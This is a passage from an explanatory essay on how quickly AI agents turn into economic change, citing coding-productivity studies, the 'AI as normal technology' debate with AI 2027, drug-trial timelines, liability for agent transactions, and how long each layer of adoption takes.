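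If three engineers had spent a year on the translation and the team had then taken the same 14 weeks to release it, the project would have taken 66 weeks instead of just under 16. The agents therefore made the translation 33 times faster but the whole project only about four times faster. The speedup for the whole project may be larger, because the team also added many unrelated features during those 14 weeks.

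### More code, but not more use

Bun is a single, unusually favourable case. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

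| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The 30% leaves out any effect from agents that work alone. They can't publish a release themselves, so the study counts their contribution as zero.

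This was not a randomised experiment, but coding tools without AI had much smaller effects, so the result isn't simply due to selecting developers who were about to get busier. Other evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which agents slowed experienced developers by 19%, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a much smaller increase in code contributions, 3.6%, from AI writing 29% of Python functions in the United States.

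Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. If people do the same amount of work as before, a standard form of this model, with the researchers' estimates filled in, is:

y = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown, and y is the same factor for the next stage. The exponents reflect an estimate that extra code substitutes poorly for human work.

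Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, compared with the observed 1.51. Applied four more times, for commits, pull requests, projects and releases, it predicts a 9% increase in releases; the observed increase was 10%. The researchers fitted the model to these same figures, so a close match is expected.

According to the formula, unlimited code would increase releases by only 9.5%, barely more than three times as much code does, because people still have to review and publish the result. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with reviewing and publishing.

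The extra software has not attracted more use, either. Before 2025, developers released at most about 50,000 new iPhone apps a month, and by April 2026 they were releasing about 100,000. Yet the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not increase. The same was true of Android apps and Chrome extensions. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find the good ones.

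App-store download figures are weak evidence about tools for AI, because such tools can be useful without many users. A connector that serves only one finance office may close that office's capability gap. The figures on releases are more relevant, since someone has to review and approve a connector too.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but they expect large economic effects to take decades because each stage from invention to widespread use has its own speed limit. After researchers invent a method, developers have to turn it into products, people and firms have to decide to use them, and their use has to spread, often with changes to organisations and laws.

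The need for real-world practice is one such limit. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, suspect that some of this learning may have to happen separately in each organisation.

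In safety-critical work, users also have to wait for evidence that a tool works. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had been using information that became available only after a doctor suspected the condition. A developer's test scores may not reveal this kind of mistake, so hospitals have reason to try a tool on their own patients before relying on it.

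The historical part of the argument is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern as electricity and computers, but countries have adopted recent technologies much sooner after their invention than older ones. Electrification shows that a useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but it doesn't show that AI will take that long.

### What the two camps agree on

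People who expect fast change reply that a sufficiently capable AI won't need all this preparation. *AI 2027* forecasts "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best people. Such a system would amount to a drop-in remote worker. *AI 2027* also forecasts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They compare this with air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the downsides of not modernising it are now obvious.

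*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement of where the two camps agree. Both expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, as industries learn to trust it and build the connections it needs. Both also think strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* writers who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

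The signatories also agree that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably by the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* side thinks developers will fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

High benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, because Kapoor and colleagues all thought AI might outperform experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They included ARC-AGI-3 among those tests, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on it in one harness is compatible with both views.

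A reader commenting on the statement suggests a better test: whether an AI can handle complicated travel bookings after ten examples or needs 10,000. If ten are enough, an agent could learn each office's habits quickly, and having to learn separately in every organisation would be much less of an obstacle.

### Why drug trials would still take years

Some delays would remain even if AI needed no practice. Narayanan and Kapoor mention drug testing, where new knowledge requires experiments on people and the burden those experiments place on society limits the pace.

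Suppose a new drug is meant to cut the risk of a heart attack from 2% a year to 1.5%, and researchers need to record about 500 heart attacks to be confident of the difference. If 5,000 people take the drug and 5,000 take a placebo, about 175 of them will have a heart attack each year, so the trial will last almost three years. AI might find a better drug, recruit patients sooner and analyse the results in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait for enough heart attacks to occur.

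A trial with twice as many people would take half as long, but it would expose twice as many to an unproven drug. It would also be too short to reveal side effects that appear only after several years. If a drug seriously harms only one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people taking it to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

Some ways to shorten the wait don't depend mainly on better software. Regulators can sometimes accept a quicker measure, such as cholesterol levels, if earlier trials have shown that it predicts heart attacks well. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's identification, partly because the disease was so common that trials soon recorded enough infections.

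### What agents lack when they deal with strangers

People can do business with strangers because institutions confirm who they are, keep records, settle disputes and make someone pay for damage. AI agents can use some of these institutions, but not easily. Suppose a university's agent orders laboratory equipment from a supplier's agent, and the wrong model arrives.

The supplier needs to know whose agent placed the order and how much that agent could spend. Each side may have a log of the sale, but a log that its owner can edit is weak evidence. The log may also leave out the instructions that led the agent to choose that model.

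An agent has no money of its own, so someone else has to bear the loss. That could be the university, the supplier or a company that made one of the models or harnesses, and their contracts may not specify who is liable. A court could decide, but suing over a $300 order would cost more than the order was worth. If agents made thousands of such purchases, the parties would need a cheaper way to settle disputes.

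Some of the missing pieces are under development, including agent identity, one of the Model Context Protocol's priorities. Software projects have a head start on records. For example, notes in Bun's version history credit several fixes to an AI reviewer. But legislators, courts and insurers have to decide who is responsible for a mistake, and faster programming does little to speed them up.

Trusted audit has wide support but is still limited in practice. Both camps in the joint statement want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, and want protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. But when outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safeguards in 2026, they published before verifying the company's fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn the HAL leaderboard into an early warning system for when agents become able to have large effects in a particular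 field.

Agents may not need a complete set of new institutions before they start work. A university could accept responsibility for its agent's orders, much as it does for its employees'. Suppliers would then know whom to hold responsible, though a university that has to pay for every mistake will probably let its agents do less.

### Remedies that go out of date

Human weaknesses barely change, so a remedy can take decades to spread and still be useful. Checklists helped bomber crews in the 1930s and still help pilots, because people still forget steps. AI's weaknesses, however, can change with each new model.

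Suppose a finance office adapts its procedures to a weakness in its AI agent and needs 30 weeks to recover the time it spent doing so. If a new model removes the weakness after 13 weeks, the office will have recovered less than half of that time. This is a realistic risk, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in about three months, and the best harnesses on OSWorld kept their lead for two to five months.

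Evidence also goes out of date. The consultants' experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the study appeared in a journal almost three years later. If a hospital ran a three-year trial of an AI tool, the developer might replace the model several times before the results were ready. The hospital could then keep the tested version and miss the improvements, or switch to a newer version without the same evidence.

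An old fix can even do harm. For example, a harness built for a weak model can interfere with a stronger model's work. Permissions also need to be reviewed again, because a new model may be able to do much more with the same access.

Some remedies last because they don't depend on what a particular model does badly. Accurate documents, clear permissions and good tests help any model, and new staff too. For example, the Bun team built its tests for a program written by people, and the agents could use them without changes. An organisation that doesn't know which weaknesses will last has good reason to start with these remedies.

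### How long each layer takes

The table gives one duration for each layer of change. The durations for connectors, models and protocols measure how soon something new can appear, while those for factories and firms measure how long a change took to spread and produce benefits, so ratios between the two groups mean little.

The figure for firms comes from electricity because AI is too recent to provide one. The first widely used AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022. Almost four years later, Demirer and colleagues found only a 30% increase in releases, and people still did much of the reviewing.

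| Layer | Start and end | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Release of the Model Context Protocol to a connector for Google Calendar | 10 days | Stein |
| Model generation | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | About 3 months | OpenAI |
| Protocol | One version of the Model Context Protocol to the next, as now planned | 6 months | Model Context Protocol |
| Law | Wall Street crash to the creation of a US securities regulator | About 5 years | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |
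| Physical plant | First electric motor in a factory to half of US factory drive | About 36 years | Devine |
| Reorganised firm | Edison's first central power station to clear productivity gains | Nearly 40 years | Narayanan and Kapoor |
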